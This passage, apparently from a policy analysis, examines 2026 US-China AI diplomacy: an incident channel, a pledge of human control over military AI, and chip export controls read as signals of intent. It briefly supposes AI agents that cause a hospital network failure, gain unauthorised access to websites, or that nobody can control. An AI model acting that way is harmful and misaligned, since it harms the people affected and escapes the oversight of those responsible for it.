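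The two governments also put the dialogue in different contexts. The Chinese Commerce Ministry placed it under the trade talks that He and Bessent lead, according to Global Times' *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry called it an "important pathway" for governing AI and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in that work, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Trump administration rejects that role for the UN.

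Trump said little to encourage Beijing. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports that on 26 September he ruled out sharing American advances in AI with China, saying that a country that is far ahead does not want to share. He added that he and Xi had spent little time on AI and had mostly discussed the new name. His refusal plainly expresses concern about relative gains. A benign leader could also have refused, but the refusal gave Chinese officials no reason to think that American caution about AI would benefit China.

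### What can an incident channel do without trust?

Suppose a computer network serving Chinese hospitals fails, and investigators trace the failure to an AI agent running on an American company's servers. Chinese officials think there is a 50% chance that the failure was deliberate. If the United States calls to say it was an accident, the officials learn almost nothing, because an attacker would say the same.

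The United States could instead send instructions for shutting the agent down. These would help the hospitals whether or not anyone in Beijing trusted Washington. They would also be evidence that the attack was an accident, because a deliberate attacker would not want to stop its own attack. If a government would send working instructions after 80% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks, receiving them lowers the chance that this attack was deliberate from 50% to 11%. The channel can therefore prevent an accident from starting a conflict even between governments that distrust each other, if they exchange information that the victim can use and test.

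A government may also have a selfish reason to report an accident. Suppose that admitting it does the government 4 units of harm through embarrassment and exposed secrets, while staying silent does 10 units if the victim discovers the accident and suspects an attack. If a prompt report would remove that suspicion, the government does better by reporting whenever the chance of discovery is above 40%. The channel should therefore work best for accidents that the other country would probably notice anyway. A government has much less reason to report a dangerous failure inside a secret laboratory, although that might be what its rival most wants to know about.

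Specialists who spoke to VOA had fairly modest uses in mind for the channel. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country, and that the governments would need technical staff to run the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected it to cover incidents that caused serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought the leaders themselves should talk quickly if an incident affected nuclear command.

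The channel would help less with deliberate attacks. The victim could use it to warn the attacker or demand an explanation, but the attacker could lie. It might be more useful when criminals or terrorists were responsible, because both governments might want to stop them. Bessent has suggested that later talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to such groups, as well as AI agents that nobody can control.

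A channel also can't guarantee that officials will answer a call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. At the Washington summit, the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This could help with a military incident involving AI, but only if officials on both sides had permission to answer.

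An incident channel also provides no information about projects that go as planned. A hostile state could report every accident honestly and still prepare to use a decisive lead against its rival. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal for now is for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

### A promise about military decisions

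By October, AI cooperation had become a possible result of the next summit, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit where Trump publicly opposed global regulation of AI. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI.

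Bessent is the source for this promise, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate more about the safety risks of AI and make sure that it "always remains under human control". This sentence covers AI in general and does not mention military decisions. It is consistent with what Bessent said, but China could also deny having promised anything about its armed forces.

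Bessent described the promise in two ways. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version could forbid a ship's defences from firing automatically at an incoming missile, which the second would allow, along with much else. Neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

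Keeping this promise, unlike the one about nuclear weapons, could put a country at a military disadvantage, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its enemies do. He also warned that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations. In the United States, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose title is now Secretary of War, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand the military's use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

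The burden of keeping a promise makes the promise more believable only if the state actually has to bear it. Neither China nor the United States can see whether the other's officers studied a machine's recommendation for an hour or approved it in two seconds. A hostile state could therefore make the promise as easily as a benign one and ignore it in wartime.

The promise also addresses only part of what a rival fears. Human control makes it less likely that a machine will start a war by mistake, but it does not protect against people who want one. If American officers used AI to plan a disarming strike on China and the president ordered it, humans would have been involved throughout.

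### Chip controls as signals

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Earlier rules had limited direct sales but still let Chinese companies rent the same chips abroad. The new rule took effect on the day the leaders met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Beijing had already threatened countermeasures.

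Chip controls are more informative than promises because they take effect at once and Chinese companies can see the results for themselves. They also directly change how capable the two countries will be. But they don't prove hostile intent, because a benign leading country might impose the same controls as one that wanted to weaken its rival, if it feared what the rival would do with the chips.

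Suppose a Chinese official is 40% confident that the United States is benign, and thinks 70% of benign leaders and 95% of hostile ones would impose such controls. The new rule lowers his confidence to 33%. If he also thinks 95% of benign leaders and 85% of hostile ones would agree to an incident channel, that agreement raises his confidence only to 35%, still below where it started. The controls may also persuade him that the American lead will last longer, which gives him more to fear if the United States is hostile.

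Bessent saw no contradiction between the two policies. He told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead", that Chinese models were dangerous, and that leading American companies were the best defence against them. In his view, the promise about military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". This position is coherent for a government that thinks its lead protects it, but a government seeking dominance would say the same thing.

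The controls still let Chinese companies buy some advanced chips under licence. Bessent said the best of these was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip. Allowing the sales might have been a reassuring signal, since a leader bent on dominance has less reason to let its rival buy useful chips. But the sales also make money for an American company, and few Chinese buyers have placed orders. Bessent attributes the low demand to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind. Chinese companies would have good reason to avoid relying on American chips if they expected Washington to cut them off later.

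Domestic politics may also explain the timing. The Trump administration moved to close gaps in its controls after an alleged spying scandal at Nvidia. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, officials in Beijing attribute the latest restrictions to divisions within the administration, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the president. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, calls Trump "Xi's best option" for stopping a spiral of further controls.

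If Beijing reads the restrictions this way, they damage its view of Trump less but make his assurances less useful. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but Trump has about two years left in office. A promise that depends on his friendship with Xi doesn't address the type shift problem, the danger that a later American government will have different aims.

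China has also done little to reassure the United States. It has offered no limit on its most capable models, and it has leverage over materials that American industry needs. It suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November. Shipments of rare-earth minerals were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. American officials could interpret these restrictions as a rival's attempt to weaken their country or as self-protection, just as Chinese officials interpret the chip controls.

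### How much reassurance has there been?

| Step | Would a hostile state do the same? | Can the other side check it? | Does it change relative capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons (2024) | Yes | No | No |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Yes | Only whether the meetings happen | Hardly |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | It would agree to one, but might use it dishonestly | Partly, when its own systems are affected | Very little |
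| Humans in military decisions (November 2026) | Yes, while the promise is undefined | No | Only if it slows one side's forces more than the other's |
| American chip controls | Yes, though a fearful benign state might too | Largely, since the rules are public | Yes, in America's favour |

The two governments have given each other some reassurance about accidents and very little about intent. They agreed most easily on steps that do not change their relative strength, as relative-gains theory predicts. A hostile state could also take those steps. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, said that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the relationship allows. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

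Several Chinese analysts think the value of the talks depends on what officials do next. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that working teams now need to put the leaders' understandings into practice. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the two presidents. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, wants Washington to take concrete steps to repair the damage from its new restrictions.

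Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, is more sceptical. He says the three summits of 2026 achieved Xi's goal, "which was to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Delay would suit China if it expects to catch up, but it would also suit the United States if chip controls are going to widen its lead. Both governments may keep talking because each expects to benefit from delay.

George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy based in Washington, defends the slow pace. He expects substance only after the two sides have built trust, and suggests they start with easier subjects such as farm trade. The trade talks have moved faster. A new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, while it was still unclear after the Shenzhen summit what the AI incident channel would cover and how it would work.

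Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December to discuss tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027. The Chinese government treats the AI dialogue as part of the trade talks. This gives senior officials regular occasions to discuss AI, but it also means that a collapse of the truce could interrupt the AI talks just as relations were getting worse. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful in such a period, but whether it survived would depend on how well the two sides protect the sensitive information that passes through it.
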